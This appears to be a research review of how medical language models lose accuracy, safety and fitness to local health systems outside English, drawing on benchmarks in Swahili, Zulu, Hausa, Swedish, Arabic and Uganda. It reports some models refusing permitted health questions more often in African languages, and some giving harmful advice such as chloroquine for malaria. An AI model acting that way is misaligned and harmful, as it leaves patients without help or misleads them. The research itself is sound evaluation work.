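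Ten of the models answered the open questions, which allowed longer responses. Another model, GPT-5.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including completeness and safety. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. The other eight models all scored lower in the lower-resource languages. Across the ten models, the share of answers scoring below 3 was 10.3% in English, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu.

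Many of these problems were language errors. The judge found incorrect or unsuitable medical terms in half of the Swahili answers and 64.2% of the Zulu ones. It found the wrong language or a confusing mixture of languages in 17.0% of Swahili answers and 30.9% of Zulu ones. Low safety scores were less common, at 16.6% for Swahili and 22.5% for Zulu. The language errors may still matter to patients, because even a safe instruction is hard to follow if it uses the wrong word for a body part.

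Outright refusals were rare. GPT-4o, which the team included only in this check, refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu but none in English. GPT-5.4 refused no questions in any of the three languages.

The accuracy loss in the large European languages has clearly shrunk since 2024. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises a 2024 study that found a drop of roughly ten points across European languages on MedExpQA, another set of Spanish exam questions. HealMed includes 75 MedExpQA questions, and each of the five proprietary models scored within one question of its English result when it answered them in Spanish. The questions have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but that applies to the English versions too.

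### More languages, and whole cases in place of exam questions

HealMed still covers few African languages. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built GlobMed-Bench, which covers 12 languages, including Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof. They tested 56 models on the six multiple-choice and inference datasets that HealMed samples. Each model answered 9,670 items in each language five times, for a total of more than 32 million answers. Almost every model did markedly worse in the four African languages.

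The accuracy gaps between languages varied with the language in which the questions were originally written, which is the most useful result for judging other benchmarks. When the questions were originally in English, accuracy was significantly lower in most other languages, even well-resourced ones. When they were originally in Spanish, the differences among well-resourced languages were notably smaller. The Spanish exams may simply differ in content, or translation may make questions slightly harder, which would give English an advantage on tests first written in English. That advantage can't explain the losses in the four African languages, which were far behind in both comparisons.

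GlobMed-Bench itself has weaknesses in those four languages. The translation software had access to a medical dictionary of about 350,000 entries, but only for eight well-resourced languages. Experts rated samples of the translations in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Zulu or Wolof. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that translation may have biased the results. They also tested the statistical significance of differences between languages using five repeated runs, so even a tiny difference can be significant if it recurs in every run.

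Multiple-choice exam questions list the correct answer among the options. Bazoge and colleagues instead used 180 written cases, for which the model had to produce a diagnosis and explain it. Two physicians wrote the cases in French and translated them into English, the reverse of the usual direction, so any clumsiness in the translation should have hurt performance in English.

Scores were still higher in English, by a mean of 0.91 points out of 18 for Llama-3.1-405B, 0.78 for BioMistral-7B, 0.49 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1. For o3 the gap was 0.08, which is compatible with no difference. Even the largest gap is about 5% of the scale.

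Scores for the final diagnosis, worth three of the 18 points, fell least. Only Llama's diagnoses were significantly worse in French, by 0.11 points. The losses in reasoning were clearer. GPT-4-Turbo mentioned the alternative diagnoses that the physicians expected in 78.1% of assessments in English and 65.0% in French. A doctor using the model to check for overlooked possibilities would notice that drop. But scores on this criterion are not very reliable, because the two physicians agreed only slightly more than chance.

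The result for o3 is also weaker than it looks. Its median score was 18 out of 18 in both languages, which left little room for a difference to show. Bazoge and colleagues also used one-sided tests that could detect only an English advantage, so a French advantage of any size would have come out as no effect. For example, the physicians gave o3 full marks for logical structure slightly more often in French (79.7%) than in English (75.3%). In the 14 cases that called for ruling out diagnoses step by step, o3 scored 0.89 points higher in English, but with so few cases and so many subgroups, this could easily be due to chance.

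### Newer models, and models that reason before answering

*Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger paired test, with 9,733 multiple-choice questions in both English and Swedish. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 points lower in Swedish than in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.4 points lower. Google's Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, scored 0.8 points lower when it wrote out its reasoning first.

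Six of the downloadable models can either answer at once or reason first, and the choice made a large difference:

| Model | Gap when answering at once | Gap when reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Mean of the six | 6.2 | 1.7 |

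The size of the language gap therefore depends partly on how a model is run. GPT-OSS-20B has a gap of eight points in its fast mode and two points when it is allowed to reason. The first column is the relevant one for a clinic that turns reasoning off to save time or money.

Swedish is related to English and is the language of a wealthy country, and reasoning may help less in languages that a model barely knows. HealMed ran Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning. Averaged over the six datasets, reasoning cut the model's accuracy loss relative to English from about 30 points to 16 in Swahili. In Zulu, the loss was about 50 points either way, because reasoning raised the Zulu score from 17% to 30% but raised the English score by just as much. These results cover only one model and two languages, but they fit the idea that longer reasoning helps only if the model has understood the question.

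Molavi and colleagues also report a misleading gap. EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained on European languages, scored six points higher in Swedish than in English because between 29% and 47% of its English replies, depending on the prompt, were invalid and so counted as wrong, not because it knew more medicine in Swedish. Invalid replies may widen or narrow any published gap for a small model.

Proprietary models also lose less accuracy than downloadable ones on questions about medical images. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same scans with questions in eight languages. Average accuracy was 67.7% in English and 62.2% in Arabic, the weakest language. The two proprietary models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, lost at most 3.5 points on average in any language, while the three downloadable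 ones lost up to 8.2.

The gap between the best and worst languages varied with the type of question. It was only 5.2 points on the hardest task, comparing scans taken at different times, where accuracy was 55.8%. It was about eight points when the question asked for the side, size or position of a finding, or when the model had to combine the scan with a written history. In those questions, more of the medical information was in the text. A gap measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the gap on another.

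The most recent models in these paired comparisons are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, from May and June 2026, and Qwen3.8-27B. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but only in Japanese, so its scores can't show a gap with English. Progress up to mid-2026 suggests that the newest proprietary models lose little accuracy in large languages, but it would be rash to assume the same for Zulu, Yoruba or Wolof without testing.

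### How translation and grading distort the score

Chen and colleagues kept the original machine translations in HealMed and tested the models on both versions to see how much the experts' corrections mattered. After adjusting for changes in the English scores, they found an average shift per dataset of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, with a shift of 6.9 on one Thai dataset. Some scores went up and others went down. A reported gap of four points on a purely machine-translated test in one of these languages could therefore be mostly an artefact of the translation.

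The translations probably explain only part of the shift in scores. Reviewers changed 1.1% of the words in Zulu and 1.8% in Swahili, but 12.1% in German (partly formatting), where scores moved less. The models also answered each question only once, using a setting that makes replies vary from run to run where the model allows it, and several were close to guessing in Zulu. Their scores would have varied between two runs of identical questions.

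Translation errors seem to explain little of the accuracy loss in Swedish. Molavi and colleagues used other language models to check the translated questions for errors, then grouped the questions by the results. Models with at least 20 billion parameters (their internal numbers) lost 3.4 points both on questions with no detected error and on questions whose translation remained in dispute. Errors that all the checking models missed could still contribute to the loss.

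Open answers avoid the limits of multiple choice but need a grader, and most teams now use a language model. In HealMed, the automated judge gave lower marks on the expert-corrected version than on the raw machine translation in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The differences were small, averaging 0.06 to 0.12 points out of 5, but they are surprising because the corrected questions were better written. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge may be biased towards the literal wording of machine translation.

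They also compared the judge with medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. In Thai, the judge's and the experts' average scores were nearly identical. In Japanese, the judge scored the answers 0.76 points lower than the experts did, and its scores agreed poorly with theirs (a concordance of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). Scoring this harsh could produce an apparent gap in Japanese even if the answers were as good as those in English. The team made no such comparison for Swahili or Zulu, the languages with the largest reported losses. GPT-5.4's top score also needs some caution because the judge, GPT-5.5, comes from the same developer.

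The language of the marking criteria can also affect a model's score. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, has detailed criteria that physicians wrote in English. In exploratory checks for *Judging the Judges* (2026), English replies to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish replies, even though a Spanish-speaking patient would prefer the Spanish ones. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the average mark of the Spanish replies.

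The last problem is that a translated exam still tests knowledge of the health system it came from, which better translation can't fix. HealMed takes questions from board exams in the United States and from exams for Spanish doctors. A perfect score in Swahili would show that a model can read Swahili and give the answers those examiners wanted, but not that it can name the malaria drug Tanzania now recommends. Exam questions also don't resemble a worried mother's message about *degedege*.

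Hisada and colleagues made two Japanese versions of the marking criteria for 79 HealthBench conversations and compared the scores they produced. One version was machine-translated, and Japanese physicians adapted the other to local practice. In one conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, the user describes acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user in Japanese to call 119, the ambulance number in Japan, and not to drive. The reply scored 0.51 out of 1 under the translated criteria, because they required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised it for not telling the user to take aspirin. It scored 0.84 under the adapted criteria. Of 54 replies from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling for help, and 48 met the adapted one.

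Across the whole test, the average score rose by only 0.027 and the models stayed in roughly the same order. But in conversations that were identical in both versions, 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria flipped, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked unchanged criteria again. Some flips came from fixing mistakes in the original criteria, one of which deducted points for correct first-aid advice. A translated benchmark can therefore be good enough to rank models and still give the wrong verdict on whether a particular answer would have helped the patient.

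## Why small and medically specialised models lose most

The models that lose most accuracy outside English are often the only ones a clinic can run. A health centre with an unreliable internet connection can't depend on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), which people usually access online. It needs a locally deployable model, one small enough to run on ordinary hardware without a network. According to Molavi and colleagues, open models with 27 billion or more parameters need 54 to 72 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone. A model with one or two billion parameters needs about three gigabytes and fits on a laptop.

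Small models are less accurate than large ones in every language, but the gap is wider outside English. In the Swedish tests, a model with three billion parameters lost 12.4 points, and one with 1.2 billion lost 12 to 14, depending on the prompt. Models with about 30 billion parameters lost only three or four points when answering immediately.

### Little text in the language

Yang and colleagues suggest that the losses come from a combination of little general text in a language, even less medical text, and tokenisers that break its words into more pieces. A model has few chances to learn words that rarely appear in its pretraining data. Even Swedish, the language of a rich country, accounts for only 0.15% of Llama 2's pretraining documents, against 89.7% for English. A small model also has fewer parameters in which to store what it learns, so its performance plausibly drops first in languages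 that are rare in its training data.

But a large model can also lose accuracy outside English. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on Arabic medical exam questions and on machine translations of those questions into English. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 15.5 points lower in Arabic than in English, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 0.5 points lower. According to public estimates, the two models used comparable orders of magnitude of training compute and text. Abouzahir and colleagues infer that the choice of data, the balance of languages and post-training matter in addition to scale.

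These questions were originally in Arabic, so translation errors should have lowered the English scores, and the true gaps may be larger. However, the instructions were in English throughout because the models did better that way in early trials.

### How a tokeniser splits a medical sentence

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from strings that are common in its own training text, so it keeps common English words whole and breaks rarer ones into fragments. Even English medical words can be split this way. *MedEIR* (2025) shows a general-purpose tokeniser splitting "ibuprofen" into *ib*, *up*, *ro* and *fen*.

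The usual measure is tokens per word, the number of tokens divided by the number of words. Here is one sentence in English and Swahili, with made-up but realistic splits:

| Language | Sentence, split into tokens | Words | Tokens | Tokens per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | the · child · has · a · fever · and · had · conv · ulsions · this · morning | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Swahili | m · toto · ana · hom · a · na · al · ip · ata · deg · ed · ege · leo · as · ub · uhi | 8 | 16 | 2.0 |

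The fragments *deg*, *ed* and *ege* mean nothing separately. The model has to learn from Swahili text that the sequence refers to convulsions, but its training data contains little Swahili. The sentence also takes 45% more tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to process.

Tokens per word exaggerates the difference in this example. The Swahili figure is 82% higher than the English one, but Swahili needs fewer words because *alipata* already means "he or she got". The same caution applies to *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), which compares 20 African languages with English. With GPT-5's tokeniser, the median African language needs 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English, while Amharic needs about 7.4 times as many and Hausa only about 1.35 times. The writing system matters a lot, since Hausa normally uses the Latin alphabet and Amharic does not. *Defragmenting Language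 Models* (2026) reports that script predicts fragmentation better than the amount of available text does. Hindi, which that study classifies as high-resource, still needs over four times as many tokens as English.

It is less clear how much fragmentation reduces accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models across 16 African languages and found that accuracy tended to be lower where words were split into more tokens, but the association was statistically significant in only about half of the tests. Even where the association was strong, fragmentation may not have been the cause, because a language with little training text tends to be both poorly tokenised and poorly learned.

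The Arabic results are a better check, because several of the models split Arabic almost identically:

| Model | English accuracy (%) | Arabic accuracy (%) | Gap | Tokens per Arabic word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 0.5 | 2.39 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 52.3 | 49.2 | 3.1 | not reported |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 57.8 | 50.3 | 7.5 | 2.06 |
| Meditron 3 70B (medical) | 58.8 | 50.5 | 8.3 | 2.45 |
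| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.6 | 42.1 | 15.5 | 2.42 |
| Med42-70B (medical) | 53.2 | 33.6 | 19.6 | 2.42 |

The last three models have nearly the same tokens per word, yet their gaps range from 8 to 20 points. DeepSeek fragments Arabic about as much but loses almost nothing. Fragmentation therefore can't explain much of the difference between models.

It may still make long questions harder. In the two models that Abouzahir and colleagues examined by question length, accuracy fell more in Arabic than in English as questions got longer. They describe their analysis as "diagnostic rather than causal", which is fair because they compared finished models without varying the tokeniser or the training text.

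### Missing medical words, or knowledge out of reach

A model can know a language fairly well and still lack its medical vocabulary. Molavi and colleagues found results consistent with this in six models answering without reasoning. The average gap in Swedish was 10.0 points on one set of clinical cases and 8.8 on questions from the American licensing exam. There was no gap on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. The researchers suggest that answering these questions may depend more on understanding the abstract than on knowing medical terms.

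Medical training in English does not necessarily teach a model the medical vocabulary it lacks in another language. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* (2026) compared search models that match Spanish clinical phrases to standard codes. A model trained on overwhelmingly English biomedical text did worse than a general-purpose one. One plausible reason is that English biomedical tokenisers split Spanish compounds such as *broncoaspiración* into too many pieces.

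In other cases the model may have the knowledge but fail to use it. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* reports that Mistral-Small answered 57.8% of questions correctly in English and 50.8% in Arabic. Of the questions it answered correctly in English, it got 29.6% wrong in Arabic. The researchers conclude that the model has knowledge it cannot access when questioned in Arabic.

That inference is premature. The model answered about 17 in every 100 questions correctly only in English, but it also answered about 10 correctly only in Arabic. By that logic, it would also have knowledge it can't use when asked in English. Some correct answers in both groups were presumably lucky guesses.

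Measurements inside the model give better evidence. The researchers estimated how strongly the model favoured the right answer after each of its layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. On Arabic questions, support for the right answer rose to English levels by the middle layers, then collapsed before the output. Questions the model got wrong in both languages showed no such rise. The finding so far covers only one model and one language, but if other languages behave the same way, developers may not need to teach the medicine again in each one, which would make the models cheaper to fix.

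### The Hausa study

Tens of millions of people in northern Nigeria and the Sahel speak Hausa. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in matched English and Hausa versions. For each disease, one question asked about treatment, one described an emergency, one invited a dangerous mistake, and one asked whether a traditional remedy was enough. In the tuberculosis question that invited a mistake, a patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop the medicine. The right answer is no, because treatment lasts six months and stopping early encourages drug resistance.

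Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. Correct answers got 2, partially correct answers got 1, and wrong, missing or unintelligible answers got 0. Harmful answers, such as recommending chloroquine for malaria, got −1.

Five locally deployable models with four to nine billion parameters averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. One frontier model from Google's Gemini family fell from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa.

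The five local models failed in different ways. Medgemma:4b, Google's smallest MedGemma, timed out on most Hausa prompts. Llama3.1:8b answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language. Gemma2:9b did best, averaging 0.67, but often refused to answer. Qwen2.5:7b fell furthest, from 1.83 to −0.33, and was one of two models that mostly failed by giving harmful answers. These are more dangerous than no answer because a patient may well act on fluent, wrong advice. Hausa has only about 1.35 times as many tokens per word as English, so the splitting of words into more tokens is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

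The study has only 128 responses. Five local models answered 24 prompts each, which leaves eight responses from Gemini, the frontier model, after failed calls to its server. The published averages for each disease add up only if all eight were about tuberculosis. By the same arithmetic, the local models averaged 1.60 in English and 0.05 in Hausa on tuberculosis alone, so the contrast remains. But the frontier model's 1.75 is based on four answers, none of them about malaria or sickle cell disease. The claim that frontier models cope much better is still believable, mainly because the proprietary models in *HealMed* lost so little in Swahili.

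The raters agreed well on correctness but poorly on harm. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters' kappa was 0.70 for correctness but only 0.22 for harm, although they gave the same harm verdict on 82.8% of responses. Most responses were not harmful, so the raters seldom flagged harm and would have agreed on about 78% of responses by chance.

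Nearly all the raters' disagreements concerned garbled or evasive Hausa replies to emergencies. One rater counted these as harmful because the patient would miss urgent advice, and the other did not. The researchers then adopted a rule that such replies are harmful only in emergencies. This lowered the local models' harm rate in Hausa from 38% to 25%, compared with an unadjusted 5% in English. The second rater also gave these models a mean correctness score of 0.18 in Hausa, so it is uncertain whether their average is below zero, but their correctness still falls sharply in Hausa.

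Neither rater had clinical training. One sickle cell question confused some models because it used a Yoruba word for the remedy. The paper's reference list has placeholders for the editions of the Nigerian guidelines, so a reader can't check which editions the correct answers were based on.

### Does medical tuning make a model worse in other languages?

The two medically tuned models in the Hausa study, medgemma:4b and BioMistral, did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size, and often did worse. Oladimeji and colleagues hypothesise that tuning in English weakened the models' ability in other languages. They could not test this without the tuning data, and they did not run the general models these two were built from.

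Molavi and colleagues tested LFM2.5-1.2B, a compact general model, in English and Swedish before and after training it on worked solutions to English medical questions. Its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 49.0% in English but fell from 23.5% to 14.5% in Swedish. After this training, more than half of its Swedish outputs never finished, and the median output was over 11,000 tokens, compared with about 600 for versions whose training included Swedish questions. Medgemma:4b's timeouts in Hausa could be the same kind of failure.

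The same English training instead raised the Swedish accuracy of EuroLLM-1.7B, whose pretraining had included Swedish, from 23.5% to 39.4%. English medical tuning therefore seems to help in another language if the model is already proficient enough in that language, and may harm performance if it isn't. Model size probably matters too. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that models tuned for translation were most likely to lose other abilities when they were small and the tuning dataset was large.

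Comparisons of medical models with their general counterparts are just as mixed:

| Medical model or training | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma-4B against Gemma-3-4B | 42.0% against 37.7%, averaged over 12 languages | Yang and colleagues |
| MedGemma-27B against Gemma-3-27B | 64.8% against 58.8%, averaged over 12 languages | Yang and colleagues |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (8B, 70B and 72B) against general counterparts | Better, generally by less than 4 points | Yang and colleagues |
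| OpenBioLLM (8B and 70B) against Llama 3.1 | Worse at both sizes | Yang and colleagues |
| English medical training of LFM2.5-1.2B | English up 11.8 points, Swedish down 9.0 | Molavi and colleagues |
| English medical training of EuroLLM-1.7B | English up 25.7 points, Swedish up 15.9 | Molavi and colleagues |

MedGemma improved in each of the 12 languages that Yang and colleagues tested, yet its smallest version mostly failed to answer in Hausa. These results are compatible because Hausa was not one of the 12 languages, and because picking an option in an exam is easier than writing advice. The Hausa study also used a compressed copy of the model. Gemma-3-4B might have timed out in Hausa as well, in which case medical tuning would not be the cause.

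Medical tuning can also weaken a model's resistance to unethical requests. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to medical ethics when a user presses for something harmful over several turns. All six medical models did worse in English, passing 8.0% to 16.4% of the conversations, compared with 13.5% to 36.1% in Japanese. The English test may have been harder, and no non-medical models took it for comparison. But in Japanese, medical versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.1 and 1.55 points lower out of 10 than the originals, so the tuning probably caused some of the failures. These scores don't measure the quality of medical advice, since a model that refused every question would pass.

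### Training as a repair

If missing training causes much of the gap, training in the missing languages should reduce it. *CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in 13 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from MedlinePlus, a US government health website, and native speakers and medical reviewers checked them.

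The models first learned from worked solutions that mixed English with the language of the question and ended with an answer in that language. Reinforcement learning followed. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, another model scored them, and training made the high-scoring answers more likely. The score was

reward = 0.65 × correctness + 0.30 × right language + 0.05 × format

Correctness ranges from 0 to 1, and each of the other terms is either 0 or 1. If the format is right, a correct Hausa answer to a Hausa question scores 1.00, a correct English answer 0.70, and a wrong Hausa answer 0.35. A half-correct answer in Hausa scores 0.675, almost as much as a fully correct one in English. This weighting makes much more sense for a patient who reads only Hausa than for a nurse who reads both languages.

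The curriculum ordered training from easier languages to harder ones. It began with French, Japanese, Spanish and Vietnamese, where the model was already right more often and so received steadier rewards. It then added Korean, Thai, Turkish and Bengali, and finally Amharic, Hausa, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, while keeping earlier material in the mix so that the model did not forget it. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 54.4%, up from 29.6% before training. When the researchers reversed the order, it reached only 36.6%, below the 50.0% it reached from the worked solutions alone. The worked solutions therefore produced most of the gain, and badly ordered reinforcement learning could undo much of it.

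The averages hide large differences between languages. For comparison, the last two columns give results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini without any special training. All figures are percentages:

| Language | Correct before training (7B) | Correct after training (7B) | In the right language after training (7B) | Correct, GPT-5-mini | In the right language, GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
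| French | 67.9 | 77.9 | 96.4 | 93.6 | 98.6 |
| Hausa | 5.1 | 43.0 | 77.2 | 89.9 | 43.0 |
| Yoruba | 0.0 | 40.9 | 77.4 | 57.0 | 32.3 |
| Swahili | 0.0 | 35.7 | 67.1 | 86.4 | 77.9 |
| Amharic | 1.0 | 17.1 | 64.8 | 41.9 | 24.8 |

After training, the model still got more than half of the Hausa and Yoruba questions wrong, and five in six of the Amharic ones. Roughly a quarter of its Hausa and Yoruba answers, and a third of its Amharic ones, were not in the language of the question. GPT-5-mini was twice as accurate in Hausa but gave most of its answers in another language. The largest CURE-MED model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 70.0% across the 13 languages, but Onyame and colleagues do not break this down by language.

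The improvement is real but may look larger than it is. The researchers discarded questions that three small models, two of them Qwen2.5 models, had all answered correctly, which lowers the scores measured before training. GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers and marked the final test. The comparison with proprietary models needs particular caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 23.6% in French, which looks more like a technical fault than a lack of medical knowledge.

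Other teams have had similar success. Yang and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B in 12 languages and raised its average from 42.0% to 57.3%, with notable gains in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Molavi and colleagues trained LFM2.5-1.2B on worked solutions to questions in both English and Swedish, which raised its Swedish accuracy from 23.5% to 52.0%. The model also improved from 21.3% to 64.8% on an exam originally written in Swedish, so the gain did not come only from learning the quirks of translated questions. But on the 840 hardest questions it scored 21.9%, barely above the 21.3% it had scored before training.

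Training on text in the target language does not always help. In the Arabic work on Mistral-Small, ordinary tuning on Arabic medical questions lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 42.6%. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when the tuning also trained the model to process each Arabic question internally more like its English translation. A supplier's statement that a model "was trained on Arabic medical data" is therefore weak evidence that it works in Arabic.

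### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer should ask for test results from the exact model and size on offer, in the language its users will write. MedGemma-27B's scores are weak evidence of how MedGemma-4B will perform, as is a good result in Swahili for Hausa. The test should use the same compression and settings as the clinic will, on similar hardware. The local models in the Hausa study were quantised, meaning their parameters were rounded to save memory, so scores for uncompressed versions may not apply to them.

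The supplier should also report how many answers were correct, incomplete, harmful, in the wrong language or missing. A single average can't distinguish a model that times out from one that recommends the wrong drug, and a clinic would need to respond differently to each.

The number of questions matters most when a supplier reports no harmful answers. If a model gives none in *n* independent answers, the highest harm rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For the frontier model's four Hausa answers, that is 53%. It would be 22% with twelve answers and 1% with about 300, provided the questions resemble the ones patients will ask.

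## Checking whether the advice fits the local health system

A model can pass every language test and still give advice meant for another country. Researchers can check for this by keeping the language the same and changing only the health system. If the advice gets worse, the model's weakness in a language such as Swahili or Hausa can't explain the change.

### Prescribing for epilepsy in Uganda

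Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, studied records from two Ugandan referral centres, covering two groups of 332 and 367 patients, nearly all of them children. At each visit a doctor had written notes and usually prescribed one or more of ten anti-seizure drugs. The researchers gave the notes up to that decision to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it for three possible prescriptions. A suggestion counted as a match only if it named exactly the drugs the doctor had chosen, regardless of dose.

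With a basic prompt, at least one of the three suggestions matched in 37% of first visits in the first group and 45% in the second. A fuller prompt that clinicians helped write raised both figures to 66%.

Two paediatric neurologists then reviewed the model's answers to the fuller prompt for 60 visits. The researchers conclude from this audit that the errors reflect Western prescribing habits rather than Ugandan practice. In one case, a neurologist agreed with the model's reasoning but pointed out that valproate is easier to get in Uganda than levetiracetam. Valproate is on the national formulary (the official list of drugs), so Ugandan doctors prescribe it more often. The model also tended to treat every new seizure as a sign that the drugs had failed, although an infection can also trigger seizures.

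The audit supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. Of the seven recurring faults they list, only the two just described clearly depend on location. Most of the others, such as losing track of which drugs a child still takes or overlooking a risky combination, would be mistakes anywhere. The neurologists also accepted the model's advice in 104 of 120 judgments, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen mostly patients whose prescriptions the model had failed to match. In many of the mismatches, then, both prescriptions were probably reasonable.

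The basic prompt did no better on American hospital records, where one of its three suggestions matched in 36% of cases. The comparison is rough because those patients were adults and the list of drugs was longer, but it means the low Ugandan scores alone are not evidence of a Western bias.

The patients' language does not explain the errors either, because the notes appear to be in English. The sample record on the data's catalogue page, *Global Health Epilepsy Dataset*, is in English, and Rajesh and colleagues describe tidying up abbreviations and brand names but no translation. Families may well have spoken Luganda or another language in the consulting room, but a doctor had turned their account into English notes before it reached the model. Where the model did favour drugs that are hard to get in Uganda, the cause was its training or a lack of information about what the pharmacy stocked.

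### Learning from fifty local patients

The researchers then tried to correct the model without retraining it. Their system, MANANA, learned from 50 patients in the first group and used 20 more to check its progress. It worked in a loop:

1. The model read a patient's notes and suggested three prescriptions.
2. A second copy of the model compared them with what the doctor had prescribed and wrote down a possible lesson.
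3. A third copy turned lessons into lasting instructions, but only when cases from at least two visits supported them.

The instructions are ordinary text, so a clinician can read and question them. One instruction is to avoid stepping up treatment after a single seizure triggered by fever. The best-performing version uses the instructions to direct a few specialist prompts, each searching the notes for one kind of information.

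The system made its final choice by combining the suggestions from five stages of its learning, giving more weight to stages that had done well on the 20 patients used for checking. Its top choice matched the doctor's prescription in 70% of cases in the first group and 75% in the second. The second result is more impressive because the system had learned nothing from that clinic. The combined vote also showed how confident the system was. In the half of cases where it was most confident, its top choice matched 90% of the time in the first group and 95% in the second, so a clinic could in principle send the other half to a specialist.

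These figures overstate how useful the system would be for difficult decisions. At second and third visits, the doctor left the drugs unchanged 85% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second, so a program that copied the last prescription would have done well. When the doctor did change the drugs, the system's three suggestions included the right combination only 39% and 56% of the time. The clinicians' prompt, with no learning from local patients, reached 34% and 46%, so learning from local cases helped only a little with these decisions.

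Matching local doctors' prescriptions also doesn't prove that a model's prescriptions are good. Doctors prescribe what is in stock and what families can afford, so a model that imitates them may learn to repeat choices made because of shortages or cost, as Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, valproate is effective but can cause serious birth defects if taken during pregnancy, so a model that tends to recommend it needs to treat teenage girls differently.

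The researchers looked separately at follow-up visits where the notes recorded fewer seizures or none, and found that one of the model's three suggestions matched the prescription 86% of the time. This is little evidence of whether the prescriptions worked, because the notes describe the period before the prescription that the model was predicting. A better test would be to follow patients after the prescription and count their seizures.

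### Guideline tests across countries

Models' exam scores show a similar difference between health systems. *AfriMed-QA* (2024) collected 15,000 English-language questions from over 60 medical schools in 16 African countries and tested 30 models. The models scored clearly lower on the multiple-choice questions than on American licensing questions. These models are now old, and they may have scored lower simply because the African questions were harder or the American ones were more familiar from training.

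*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by using the same patient in both versions of a question. The study draws on *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors that has an American edition and an international one based partly on British and European guidelines. The researchers found places where the editions disagree, such as the threshold for a diagnosis or the first drug to try, and built 731 patient descriptions around them. Each description had one set of correct answers for the United States and another for the international edition. The researchers then asked seven of Google's Gemini models to write treatment plans, telling them which region each plan was for.

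The table shows the share of plans that followed the right edition, averaged over the seven models. Some figures are calculated from the differences Bergamaschi and colleagues report.

| What the model had to work with | United States | International | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient description and region | 69% | 58% | 11.1 |
| The same, plus a web search | 69% | 62% | 6.5 |
| The same, plus the right edition's guidance | 82% | 77% | 5.4 |

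When a case comes from outside the United States, a model might use local terms, such as 999 for the British emergency number, but still apply American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. A British reader could easily mistake such an answer for British advice. Local wording is therefore weak evidence that the advice fits the local health system, even when both countries use the same language.

The last row shows the effect of retrieval, which means fetching documents, such as guidelines, and giving them to the model with the question. Retrieval roughly halved the gap, but only when it supplied the right document. With the other region's edition, the models scored lower than they had with no guidance. The same happened with outdated guidance in a separate set of 630 cases. A retrieval system that found the 2004 paper describing Tanzania's old malaria policy could therefore do more harm than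 no retrieval.

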